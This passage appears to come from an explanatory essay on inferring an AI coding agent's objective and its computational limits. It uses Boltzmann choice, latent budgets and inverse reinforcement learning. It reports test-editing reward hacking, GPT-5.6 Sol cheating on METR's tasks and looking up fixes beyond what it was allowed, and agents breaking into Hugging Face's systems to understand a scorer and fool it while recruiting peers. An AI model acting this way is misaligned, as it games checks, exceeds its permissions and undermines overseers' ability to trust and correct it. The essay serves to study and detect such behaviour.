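An agent can also decide after each step whether to keep computing. The value of a further computation is how much it is expected to improve the agent's choice, minus the utility lost by running it. Psychologists use a similar idea, called resource rationality, to model people as maximising expected utility minus the utility lost by thinking. If the coding agent would otherwise ask for help, finding the fault raises its utility by 0.5. If each step lowers utility by 0.02, the next step is worth taking when it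 has more than a 4% chance of finding the fault. An agent that uses this rule one step at a time may stop too early, because a step that finds nothing can still make later steps more likely to succeed.

A computation that cannot change the choice has no value. An agent pursuing easy passes (P) would rather edit the test than repair the code, so it has no reason to look for the fault and edits the test straight away. An agent pursuing W has a reason to look. Under this model, reading a lot of code before editing the test is therefore evidence against P.

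Satisficing is Simon's rule of taking the first option that reaches an aspiration level, and it requires no estimate of the value of searching. A W agent with a level of 0.4 that considers asking for help first will ask at once, even if the fault is one step away. With a level of 0.8, it keeps searching and asks only if the level falls to 0.5 before it finds the fault. Russell and Subramanian regard satisficing as useful for describing real decision makers but not as a general guide to designing agents.

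These rules predict different responses when the programmer changes the task, assuming that the agent pursues W:

| Change | Boltzmann choice | Fixed budget of five steps | Value of computation | Satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fault is ten steps away instead of three | No change | Asks instead of repairing | Stops if further search no longer seems worth its cost | Searches longer, and asks if its aspiration level falls far enough |
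| Repairing is worth 2 instead of 1 | Repairs more often | No change | Searches longer before asking | No change |
| The agent considers asking first | No change | No change | No change | Asks at once if asking is good enough |

### Treating the budget as a hidden variable

The programmer usually doesn't know the agent's budget, and it may vary from one decision to the next. The latent inference budget model of Jacob and colleagues estimates it from behaviour. Before each decision, the agent draws a budget b from a distribution of its own. It then runs a search algorithm for b steps and chooses an action using whatever it has found. The modeller sees only the action, so its predicted probability is a sum over all the budgets the agent might have had:

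P(a | x) = Σ p(b) × π(a | x, u, b).

Here p(b) is the probability of budget b, and π(a | x, u, b) is the probability that an agent with utility function u and budget b takes action a in situation x. The modeller chooses the utilities and the budget distributions that make the observed actions most probable. Agents, or groups of agents, can share an objective but have different budgets, such as chess players who all want to win.

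For example, suppose the coding agent has a budget of five steps in 70% of runs and twenty steps in the other 30%. It always repairs a fault three steps away, but it repairs a fault ten steps away only when it has twenty steps. The programmer can therefore infer the budget from a repair of the farther fault, but not from a repair of the nearer one.

The modeller needs only one search to compute the sum over possible budgets if the agent's algorithm is an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any point and still give an answer. Such a search gets from its state after five steps to its state after six with a small, fixed amount of work, so a single search of twenty steps also produces the results for every smaller budget. Running a separate search for each of the twenty budgets would take 210 steps.

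The modeller still has to guess which algorithm the agent uses. An agent that reads files in alphabetical order may take ten steps to find a fault that one starting from the error message would find in two.

### Mazes, colours and chess

Jacob and colleagues first tested the model on artificial agents in mazes with five exits, each with its own reward. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead and used a rough formula, based on the distance and reward of each exit, to judge the positions they reached. The latent budget model correctly predicted 44% of their next moves in held-out positions, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model and 16% for a model that assumed every agent looked 20 moves ahead. It also recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly, while the fitted Boltzmann parameter did not differ significantly between agents that looked 1 move ahead and those that looked 20.

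The researchers generated the data from the model, so this experiment shows that the method works when its assumptions are true. The baselines were also very weak. An agent in the maze can move in four directions, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time, more often than the Boltzmann model was.

The second test used 46,994 rounds of a game in which one person describes one of three colours and another tries to pick it out. A literal speaker might call a purple patch "purple", while one who thinks about the listener might call it "blue" if another patch could also pass for purple. The budget is the number of steps of this reasoning, and the models had to predict the target colour from the speaker's words. When the researchers grouped players by skill, the latent budget model was right in 84.0% of cases and the Boltzmann version in 83.9%. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, the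 latent budget model was right in 82.7% and the Boltzmann version in 83.5%. A model with no reasoning about the listener reached 83.3%.

The inferred budgets made more sense than these scores suggest. The model represented the weakest players as entirely literal speakers and stronger ones as a mixture of literal and more sophisticated speakers. When the researchers grouped rounds by difficulty, the model inferred the extra reasoning only in the hardest rounds. The Boltzmann parameter showed no pattern as easy to interpret.

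In chess, the budget was the number of positions a search program examined before choosing a move. The latent budget model predicted 44.17% of people's moves, and the best competing model predicted 43.84%. The competing model also used search, but it varied how closely the search followed the moves people usually play, rather than the amount of search. A neural network that imitated human moves without searching reached 42.06%. The test set contained 12,040 moves, so the gain over the best competing model was about 40 moves. The inferred budgets again looked sensible, rising with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game.

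The gains on human data are therefore very small, and in one case negative. But these experiments may understate the value of the approach, because every level of skill and difficulty in the test data also appeared in the data used to fit the budgets. A budget model should have its greatest advantage over Boltzmann choice when a task is much harder than any the modeller has seen, for example when a fault is ten steps away and all previous faults were three steps away.

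### Agents that plan part of the way

The coding agent described so far searches once and then acts, but real agents often make part of a plan, carry it out and then plan again. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann et al., 2020) models this behavior. The agent draws a random limit on the number of states it will examine, searches up to that limit, and follows a partial plan to a promising state. It makes a new plan when the old one runs out or something unexpected happens. Most of its mistakes come from plans that stop too early, rather than from random errors in carrying them out.

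This changes how an observer should interpret wasted effort. In one example, an agent in a maze wants a blue gem behind two locked doors. It picks up one key, sets off, and turns back when it discovers that it needs another. In another, the agent uses its only key on the first door and can never reach the gem. An observer who assumes good planning would struggle to explain why an agent that wanted the blue gem did this. An observer who uses the replanning model can explain it easily, because the agent planned only as far as the first door.

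A coding agent can get stuck in the same way. Suppose it deletes an old log to free disk space and then finds that the log contained the only record of the fault. If the agent plans only a few steps ahead, the deletion is weak evidence about its objective. An observer who assumes it planned the whole task might conclude that finding the fault wasn't its objective.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program infers the goal by keeping a collection of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. After each observed action, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the action well. It extends a plan only when the agent reaches the plan's end, so it doesn't need to solve the whole problem for every possible goal in advance.

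In a pilot study, eight people guessed the agent's goal as they watched ten sequences of actions, six of them flawed. The program's guesses correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a method that assumed Boltzmann choice. When an agent turned back for a key, the Boltzmann method kept favouring the wrong gem because it treats random error as a fairly likely reason for undoing an earlier action.

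The program also identified the agent's goal more often than a standard Boltzmann method in three of four types of problem. In one type, an agent was carrying out one of 20 kinds of attack on computer servers. After three-quarters of the actions, the program ranked the right goal first in 87% of cases, compared with 5% for the Boltzmann method, which is no better than chance. The Boltzmann method failed mostly because there were about 10³⁰ possible states and its calculations did not converge. It reached 100% when the researchers gave it the observed sequences in advance, so that it could concentrate on the relevant states.

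The replanning model's main advantage in these tests was therefore that it needed little enough computation for an observer to use. The researchers had also generated the imperfect sequences with their own model. But on sequences from five people, the program was still right 79% of the time in the maze problem and 73% in a block-stacking problem, so its accuracy doesn't depend entirely on the agent planning exactly as the model assumes.

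### What counts as the budget of a language model

For an agent built on a language model, the budget could be how many tokens it generates while reasoning, how many times it uses a tool such as a search engine, or how many separate attempts it makes. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes internal budgets, which an agent spends on computation, from external budgets, which it spends on actions.

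The limit a developer sets on tool use may have little effect on how often an agent uses its tools. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro difficult questions that required web searches. Raising the limit on each tool from 30 uses to 100 increased the average number of searches only from 13.77 to 14.24. The agent usually stopped because it thought it had an answer or was stuck. In such cases the limit rarely matters, so a forecaster needs a model of when the agent stops. When Liu and colleagues showed the agent how many tool uses it had left, it answered 12.8% of the questions correctly with a limit of ten, about the same as the 12.6% it answered correctly with a limit of 100 and no such information.

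An agent can also use more of one kind of computation when it has less of another. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight language models at different levels of "reasoning effort", a setting that developers can use to control how much a model thinks. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 5.4 model calls per task at low effort and 21.5 with reasoning switched off. A count of reasoning tokens alone would have missed these extra calls and made the agent with reasoning off appear to do less work.

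A second attempt can succeed where a longer first attempt would have continued with the wrong approach. Sun and colleagues had agents start at low effort and try again at the highest effort only if the first attempt failed an external check. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out at the command line, this raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate to 83.0%, from 76.1% with a single attempt at the highest effort. A coding agent with a reliable test suite can use the same method, but if it edits the tests, it can no longer rely on them to check its work.

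How an agent was trained sometimes better indicates which model fits it. According to Sun and colleagues, Inkling's developers trained it with a penalty for each token and an adjustable effort value. This resembles Russell and Subramanian's case in which time carries a fixed penalty. Kimi K3's developers penalised it for exceeding a token budget on each problem, which is closer to a deadline. An agent trained like Inkling should search longer when success is worth more, while one trained like Kimi K3 should mostly stay within its budget. Both predictions assume that training worked as intended and that its effects carry over to new tasks.

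### Does a larger budget change what the agent does?

The evidence on effort settings is mixed. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, on six kinds of reasoning problem. On arithmetic, the models used almost the same number of reasoning tokens at low and high effort. Whatever the setting, they used more tokens on problems that took people longer to solve. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit, and that the models learned during training how much to think about each problem.

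Sun and colleagues found that the effort setting acted more like a multiplier on spending. On Terminal-Bench tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, its average cost was about 2.5 times as high at extra-high effort as at low effort. An agent that stopped as soon as it found a solution would have spent about the same at both. The two studies used different models, and Hu and Wang's problems were short puzzles, while Sun and colleagues' included long tasks with many actions. Neither result gives a general rule, so a programmer has to measure how the setting affects the particular agent.

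If a larger budget simply continued the same search for longer, the agent would still solve every task it solved with a smaller budget. In Sun and colleagues' experiments this often failed to happen. When GPT-5.6 Sol moved from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before. Random variation could explain this, because each agent attempted each task only once per setting. In a further test with four runs per task, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce. They therefore count against a fixed budget with a deterministic search, but not against a model in which the budget or the search varies between runs. (Longer reasoning can also make an agent less consistent, which a later section discusses.)

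Higher effort also changed which actions the agents took. In SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from real software projects, the project history sometimes contained the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the agent still tried to find an answer online in 68.2% of tasks at extra-high effort, and its success rate fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

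A forecaster who modeled more effort as a larger β would have missed this, because a larger β only makes the agent more likely to choose actions it already rates highly. More computation can let the agent find new actions, including ones the programmer would rather it didn't find. The shift doesn't reveal the agent's objective here, because copying a correct fix from the history serves both W and P.

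A more detailed test compares the moves an agent considers with the move it makes. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play a board game won by the first player to get four pieces in a row. They used another language model to turn 9,696 written reasoning traces into trees of the moves and replies the player had considered, then tested several rules for predicting the player's move. One rule used the whole tree and assumed that each side would choose its best reply. Another, which they called myopic, judged only the position immediately after each candidate move.

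The myopic rule predicted the choices of every fitted language model better than the full-tree rule did. When the two rules disagreed and one was right, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. To check whether the reasoning affected the choice, the researchers deleted parts of three models' reasoning traces and had the models choose again. Removing everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of cases. Restoring only the passages about the move and its immediate consequences reduced this to between 2.5% and 4.5%, and restoring the deeper analysis made almost no further difference.

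In this game, the number of candidate moves an agent considers is a more useful measure than the length of its reasoning, which is a poor guide to how far ahead it effectively plans. Models that considered more candidates won more often, while greater depth made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for breadth. These results come from one game and from models whose developers make their full reasoning available, so they may not apply to a current coding agent. But they suggest that a programmer should record which repairs the agent considered as well as how long it thought.

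An agent may also settle on an action well before it stops reasoning. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang et al., 2026) tracks language models' preferences between actions as the models reason about moves in simple grid worlds. The preferences became more definite around the point where a model committed to a move. If coding agents behave similarly, extra computation could change the action before that point but would mostly be wasted after it.

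More reasoning doesn't improve every kind of decision equally. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) distinguishes between losses due to gathering poor information and losses due to using information badly in the final choice. Across eight language models, extended reasoning reduced losses in the final choice by 10.9 percentage points, but losses in information gathering by only 3.0. A coding agent with a larger reasoning budget might therefore draw better conclusions from the files it has opened but still open the wrong ones. A model of the agent that has a single budget for the whole task would not capture this difference.

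### Do language models budget sensibly?

The value-of-computation model assumes that an agent can judge, at least roughly, whether more thinking will help. Hu, Roshan and Varma found some support for this in *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026). They gave language models a list of variables and some experimental results, and asked which two variables determined the outcome. The models usually checked the possible pairs one by one when there were few variables, but with more variables they tended to go through the results and eliminate the pairs that didn't fit. The models made this switch less often for logical relationships where each result eliminated fewer pairs.

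The researchers interpret this as a sensible way to limit computation, which the models learned without being explicitly penalized for using more. But problem size left most of the variation in strategy unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of only 0.16 in the best statistical model. The models may also have learned which methods usually accompany long lists without weighing how much computation each one takes.

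Other results are less favourable. When Sun and colleagues asked language models to choose their own effort level from a description of the task, the choices were not consistently better than random ones. Lin and colleagues asked five leading agents to estimate, while working, how much more of their budget they would need. Better agents did not reliably make better estimates (the correlation was only about 0.35).

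For current agents, a programmer should therefore estimate the budget from behaviour rather than assume that the agent chooses it well. The programmer can plant faults at known distances in a set of projects, fit a distribution of budgets to the results on the easier projects, and use it to predict the results on the harder ones. If an agent has a budget of five steps in 70% of runs and twenty in the rest, it should repair a fault ten steps away in 30% of runs and never repair one twenty-five steps away. Boltzmann choice predicts the same repair rate at both distances.

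## Inferring the objective and the limits together

Planting faults at known distances reveals an agent's search budget only if the programmer already knows that the agent pursues working code (W). An agent that pursues easy passes (P) would edit the test no matter how close the fault was. Usually the programmer is unsure of both the objective and the limits, and has to infer both from the same actions.

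### One edited test and two unknowns

Bayes' rule can handle both unknowns at once. If the agent takes action a in situation x, the probability of each combination of an objective u and a rationality parameter β becomes

P(u, β | a, x) = p(a | x, u, β) × P(u, β) / Σ p(a | x, u′, β′) × P(u′, β′).

Here P(u, β) is the programmer's prior probability for that combination, p(a | x, u, β) comes from the choice rule, and the sum runs over all the combinations. An inference budget or a false belief can replace β.

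Suppose the programmer initially thinks W and P equally likely, then sees the agent edit the test once. At β = 2, Boltzmann choice gives the edit a probability of 0.55 under P and 0.09 under W, so the probability of P rises to 0.86. At β = 0.5, the edit has a probability of 0.40 under P and 0.25 under W, so the probability of P rises only to 0.61. The programmer will therefore be fairly sure that the agent pursues P if they think it is careful, but much less sure if they think it is careless.

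A programmer who gives even odds to the two values of β starts with four equally likely combinations. After the edit, their probabilities are:

| Objective | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Working code (W) | 0.196 | 0.069 |
| Easy passes (P) | 0.307 | 0.427 |

The probability of P is now 0.73. The odds on β have barely changed, but β and the objective are now correlated. If the agent pursues W, it is probably careless (74%), and if it pursues P, it is more likely to be careful (58%). Evidence from an unrelated task that the agent is careful would therefore count against it here, by raising the probability of P to 0.86.

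More runs help to identify both the objective and β. If the agent edits the test in all five of five runs, the probability of P reaches 0.98 and the probability that β is 2 reaches 0.82. But these results depend on the short list of candidates. Suppose the programmer adds an agent with objective W and β = −2, which tends to do whatever is worst for working code. It edits the test with probability 0.67, more often than a P agent with β = 2, so every further edit is evidence for this perverse agent over the P agent. Most programmers would leave it off the list, but they would need a reason other than the data.

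### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a developer supplies a reward function and a program finds a policy that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the policy or from demonstrations of it. Most methods start with a candidate reward function, compute how an agent with that reward would behave, compare this behavior with the demonstrations and adjust the candidate. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, calls the problem inherently ill-posed because several reward functions can have the same optimal policy.

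How much this matters depends on what the inferred reward function is for. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any reward function that produces good imitations is enough for imitating an expert, but understanding an agent requires the correct one.

An observer can remove some of the ambiguity by watching the agent in different environments, for instance with the test file writable as well as read-only.

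An agent's errors can also help reveal its objective. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational agent avoids a hole whatever its reward function, so its choice reveals nothing. An over-optimistic agent risks the hole to head for the larger reward, which shows where that reward is. With the read-only test, a W agent at β = 2 asks for help in 27% of runs and a P agent in 17%. If the programmer knows β, a hundred runs would typically turn even odds into about 25 to 1 in favour of the correct type, whereas the behaviour of perfect maximisers would never reveal their type.

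### Every behaviour fits every objective

The perverse agent is one case of a general problem that Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) describe in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and limits, so it serves as a choice rule. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

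Their theorem says that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof takes one line, because one such planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives. For a coding agent that always edits the test, the compatible pairs include:

- a planner that maximises reward, with a reward of 1 for editing and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that minimises reward, with a reward of −1 for editing and 0 for anything else;
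- a planner that ignores reward and always edits, with a reward of 0 for everything.

Watching the agent in more environments doesn't rule out any of these pairs, because each one reproduces the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations nobody has seen.

Mindermann and Armstrong argue that choosing the simplest compatible pair would not reliably identify the agent's objective. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running a compatible pair's planner on its reward function gives the policy, so the pair's program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But a few extra lines turn a program for the policy into any of the three pairs above, so these pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function of any sensible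 pair also gives another compatible pair, almost equally simple, with the opposite objective.

The odd pairs can be more sophisticated than lookup tables. Suppose the agent really does pursue P with β = 2. A planner that ignores its reward function can have that entire calculation built in and carry it out whatever reward function it is given. This is the same model with its parts relabelled, so neither fit to the data nor program length can count against it.

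Parts of the argument are less secure. Program length depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the sensible pair could be the shortest of all. The claim that the sensible pair is more complex than the odd ones is also a conjecture, and the support for it comes from humans: their biases are detailed, they disagree about what is rational, and many attempts to find a simple method have failed. An AI agent might have a much simpler objective and simpler limits than a person. But the sensible pair and its negative are nearly equal in complexity whether or not the conjecture is true, so simplicity still can't determine which pair is right. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the observer has to add "normative assumptions" about the reward function or the planner, which observation cannot supply.

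### Why the split still matters to a forecaster

Somebody who knows an agent's complete policy and only wants to predict the agent as it is now can ignore all this, because every compatible pair makes the same predictions. It is also pointless to ask whether an agent minimises W or maximises the negative of W, since these are two descriptions of one agent. (A programmer can distinguish that agent from one that pursues P. When the test file is read-only, the P agent repairs the code and the minimiser of W asks for help.)

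The split matters when somebody changes the agent. Suppose the developer releases a new version that makes fewer errors. If the old agent pursued W with β = 0.5, raising β to 2 cuts its edits from 25% of runs to 9%. If it pursued P, the same change raises them from 40% to 55%. If its planner ignores reward, we should expect no change. Our expectations for the new version therefore depend on which parts of the present behaviour we count as mistakes.

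Paul Christiano made a similar point about people in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). In his "easy" version of the problem, the solver has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thinks this problem remains wide open. A perfectly accurate model of the person only reproduces their behavior, mistakes included, so doing better requires saying which actions are mistakes. The model of the person's errors is therefore "the main affair". He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for running a company or designing a city. Fixing one failing test seems closer to driving, though coding agents now take on much larger jobs.

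### Learning the limits from data

Armstrong (2016), in *What does an imperfect agent want?*, suggested that the best approach might be to model a person's irrationality automatically. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried something similar by training a neural network to act as the planner. They knew this couldn't work without extra assumptions, so they assumed that the agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. Because that doesn't rule out the agent that minimises reward, they also assumed either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer knows its objective in some of the tasks.

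They tested this on simulated agents that moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One agent was optimal, five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence about where a move would take them, and six more were Boltzmann versions of these. They inferred the rewards from 8,000 demonstrations, planned the best route for the inferred rewards, and measured how much of the maximum true reward that route earned.

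| What the method assumes | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| The agent follows Boltzmann choice | 79.7% |
| Learned planner, starting close to optimal | 85–86% |
| Learned planner, objective known in 7,000 demonstrations | 89.5% |
| Learned planner, neither extra assumption | −4% to 3% |

Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the inferred objective was worthless without an extra assumption. Even so, one version of the method without extra assumptions predicted behaviour best. Shah and colleagues moved the walls, kept the rewards the same, and had each method predict the agents' moves. For the optimal agent, this version predicted 72.4% of moves correctly, and no other method exceeded 63.6%. The rewards it inferred were worth only 2.6% of the maximum.

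A hand-written planning algorithm that assumed an optimal agent did the reverse, predicting only 25.7% of that agent's moves but recovering rewards worth 98.1% of the maximum. (Several moves are often equally good, which makes high accuracy difficult for any method.) So a model that predicts held-out choices well hasn't necessarily found the agent's objective.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the advantage of learning the biases is much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planning algorithm with a neural network. Their results support this only for agents without random noise. For those agents, the exact algorithm earned between 87.5% and 98.9%, even when the agent was biased. For two of the noisy agents it earned 8.7%, and its average over all twelve agents was 71.9%, well below the learned planners.

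In these grids, an unmodelled bias usually harmed inference less than unmodelled noise did. This is probably because most of the biased agents still ended up at the best square, which is all an observer needs to see to infer the objective. When a coding agent runs out of steps before it finds the fault, the point where it stopped doesn't reveal its objective in this way.

### How wrong the choice rule can be

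Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved which errors in the assumed choice rule still let an observer infer a sufficiently accurate reward function. If the observer assumes perfect maximisation, any departure from it can lead to the wrong reward function. If the observer assumes Boltzmann choice, an error in β is the only kind that still guarantees that the inferred reward function ranks all policies correctly. A weaker guarantee, that the inferred reward function has the right optimal policies, holds for any agent that takes every action sometimes and its best actions most often.

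A wrong β is harmless here because Skalse and Abate assume the observer knows the whole policy. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every utility, so a programmer who knows all the probabilities but assumes twice the true β infers utilities that are half as large as they should be, but in the right order and proportion. A wrong β changed the verdict on the edited test a great deal because a single edit doesn't reveal all the probabilities, so the verdict depended on the assumed β.

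The weaker guarantee also doesn't cover the agent that runs out of search steps or the one that wrongly believes it may not change the library, because both mostly ask for help when repairing would be better under W.

Models of agents that act over many steps also need a discount factor, the weight given to a reward one step later, and a transition function, the probabilities of what each action leads to. Skalse and Abate showed that under every standard choice rule, an error in either can make the inferred reward function wrong, but they expected a small error to leave it roughly correct. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), shows that this is not guaranteed. They measured the distance between reward functions from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way. However close the assumed discount factor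 is to the true one, the inferred reward function can be 0.5 away from the true one, which makes the two nearly unrelated.

For example, suppose an agent gains 990 for opening the test file and loses 1,000 for closing it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two cancel exactly and have no effect on behaviour, so an observer who assumes 0.99 cannot rule them out. With a discount factor of 0.98, the later loss counts as only 980 when the agent opens the file. Each visit then brings a net gain of 10, far more than anything else at stake in the failing-test example.

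Small errors in the observed behaviour can be equally serious. Two agents with β = 2 might both care about the code only a hundredth as much as the W agent, with one wanting it to work and the other wanting it broken. No action's probability differs by more than 0.01 between them, so even several hundred runs would not reliably tell them apart.

These are worst cases. An observer has no reason to choose a reward function with huge rewards that cancel out, and a preference for small or sparse rewards would exclude it. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the candidates in this way might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward function is still among them. A programmer who considers only W and P has restricted the candidates very strongly, and will be confidently wrong if the agent has some other objective. According to Skalse and Abate's longer article, the experiments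 in *Human irrationality* found that the error in the inferred reward shrank as the model of behaviour improved, which is somewhat reassuring. But the same article cites Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that a wrong list of the agent's available actions was sometimes catastrophic. Both findings concern models of people, but the second seems particularly relevant to coding agents, which often find options that the programmer hadn't thought of.

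### What developers know about an AI system

Developers have information about an AI agent that nobody has about a person, and some of it can supply the missing assumptions.

Developers know what they rewarded in training. This looks like Shah and colleagues' assumption that the observer knows the objective in some tasks, but the agent may end up with a different objective from the one rewarded. If a developer rewarded passing tests and the agent never had a chance to edit the tests, agents pursuing W and P would both have earned full marks. Treating the training reward as the known objective would then assume P without evidence against W. It is safer to use the training reward to set the prior, so a programmer who knows that passing tests earned the reward should take P seriously from the start.

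Programmers also control the environment. They can restart the agent from the same state, lock the test file, state clearly what is allowed, or provide a larger budget. In principle, the theorem still holds after any number of such experiments, because a planner could follow a different rule in each one. The experiments become informative once we assume that the agent plans the same way in all of them. This assumption is more plausible for a fixed neural network than for a person, whose habits may vary with the occasion.

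With that assumption, the programmer doesn't need to know β. If the agent edits less when it works more carefully, that favours W, and if it edits more, that favours P. The programmer has to check that the extra effort hasn't led the agent to new actions, as it did when GPT-5.6 Sol looked up fixes in project histories.

Finally, developers can examine more than the agent's choices, including the text a language model writes while it reasons, the files it opened, and the network's internal activity. These records are evidence about the planner, whereas the theorem applies to an observer who has only the policy. The records still need interpretation, because a statement such as "the test must be out of date" could be the agent's reason for an edit or an excuse for it.

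Inverse reinforcement learning should in some ways suit language models. *rePIRL* (2026) treats the prompt and the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Each action adds a token to the text, so the observer knows the transition function exactly. This removes one of Skalse and Abate's problems, unless the agent runs programs or searches the web. *rePIRL* aims to recover a reward for each token from an expert's solutions, so that developers can use it to train reasoning models. It leaves out the discount factor for simplicity, which would be risky if the aim were instead to discover a model's objective.

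*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) also uses the method for training. Language models write candidate reward functions as code and keep improving the ones that best explain an expert's demonstrations. The paper tests this on simulated robots, a grid world with written instructions, and tasks on Android phones. A person can read and check the resulting reward function, which would be valuable for studying an AI agent's objective, but the experts in these experiments were not language models with unknown objectives.

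*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) comes closer to that aim. It recommends using inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the objectives that human feedback has built into reward models, citing Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) as an example. The hardest test for any such method would be to train a model on a reward that the investigators don't know and see whether they can recover it, including when W and P lead to different actions.

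### An agent that cheats and an agent that can't do the task

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, ran into the problem of two unknowns when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

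METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
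| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each treatment assumes something different about the agent. If we read the time horizon as a measure of ability, counting a cheat as a failure implies that the agent could not have done the task honestly. That would be reasonable for an agent that pursues W and cheats only as a last resort. But an agent that pursues P cheats whenever cheating is easier, so we can't tell from its cheating whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting a cheat as a success measures how well the agent gets a pass by any means, which is success by the standard of P. Discarding the attempts assumes they would have turned out like the others, and it left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks.

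Suppose the coding agent faces ten hard projects, repairs the code in two, edits the test in six and gives up on two. Its success rate is 20% if the edits count as failures, 80% if they count as successes and 50% if those projects are left out. Its ability to repair could be anywhere between 20% and 80%, and no statistical method will narrow that range, because nobody saw what the agent would have done in the six projects if it hadn't edited the test. To find out, the programmer has to lock the test files and run those six again, much as Sun and colleagues did when they took away GPT-5.6 Sol's access to the project history.

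METR does not consider any of its three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, so the prior did most of the work. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

METR also found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open, and said that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less. This follows from Bayes' rule. A P agent at β = 2 edits the test in 55% of runs, so its chance of making no edits in ten runs is about 1 in 3,000. If it hides nine edits out of ten, the chance that the programmer sees no edits in ten runs is 57%. Seeing no edits is therefore good evidence for W only if the programmer would have noticed any that were made.

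### Rival motives for the same attack

The following month, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tried to find out why. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged.

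The agents might have wanted to steal the answers to their tasks, to find legitimate solutions, or to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. METR concluded that the main motive was to understand the scorer. The break-in alone fits all three motives, so the evidence for this conclusion comes from what the agents knew and believed. They had already worked out how to produce the expected answers, so they had little reason to steal them. Many were confident that their tasks were impossible, so they were unlikely to be looking for legitimate solutions. They also believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way, so they wanted to know exactly what it checked.

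That belief was false. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents' existing answers would have passed. An observer who assumed that the agents knew how OpenAI scored them would have been baffled by their behaviour, or would have invented another objective to explain it, much as someone might conclude that the wasp wants to be trapped.

An interest in passing their own tasks doesn't explain everything the agents did. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, and joined partly because they thought it would help the others and were generally inclined to help their peers. Some ran experiments for the group that risked failing their own tasks. This is weaker evidence of a second objective than it seems, because the agents that recruited volunteers often approached those with little budget left, and told at least one that it had no chance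 of a good score anyway. An agent in that position would give up very little by helping, even if it cared only about its own score. To separate the two motives, an investigator would need cases in which agents gave up a good chance of passing to help the group.

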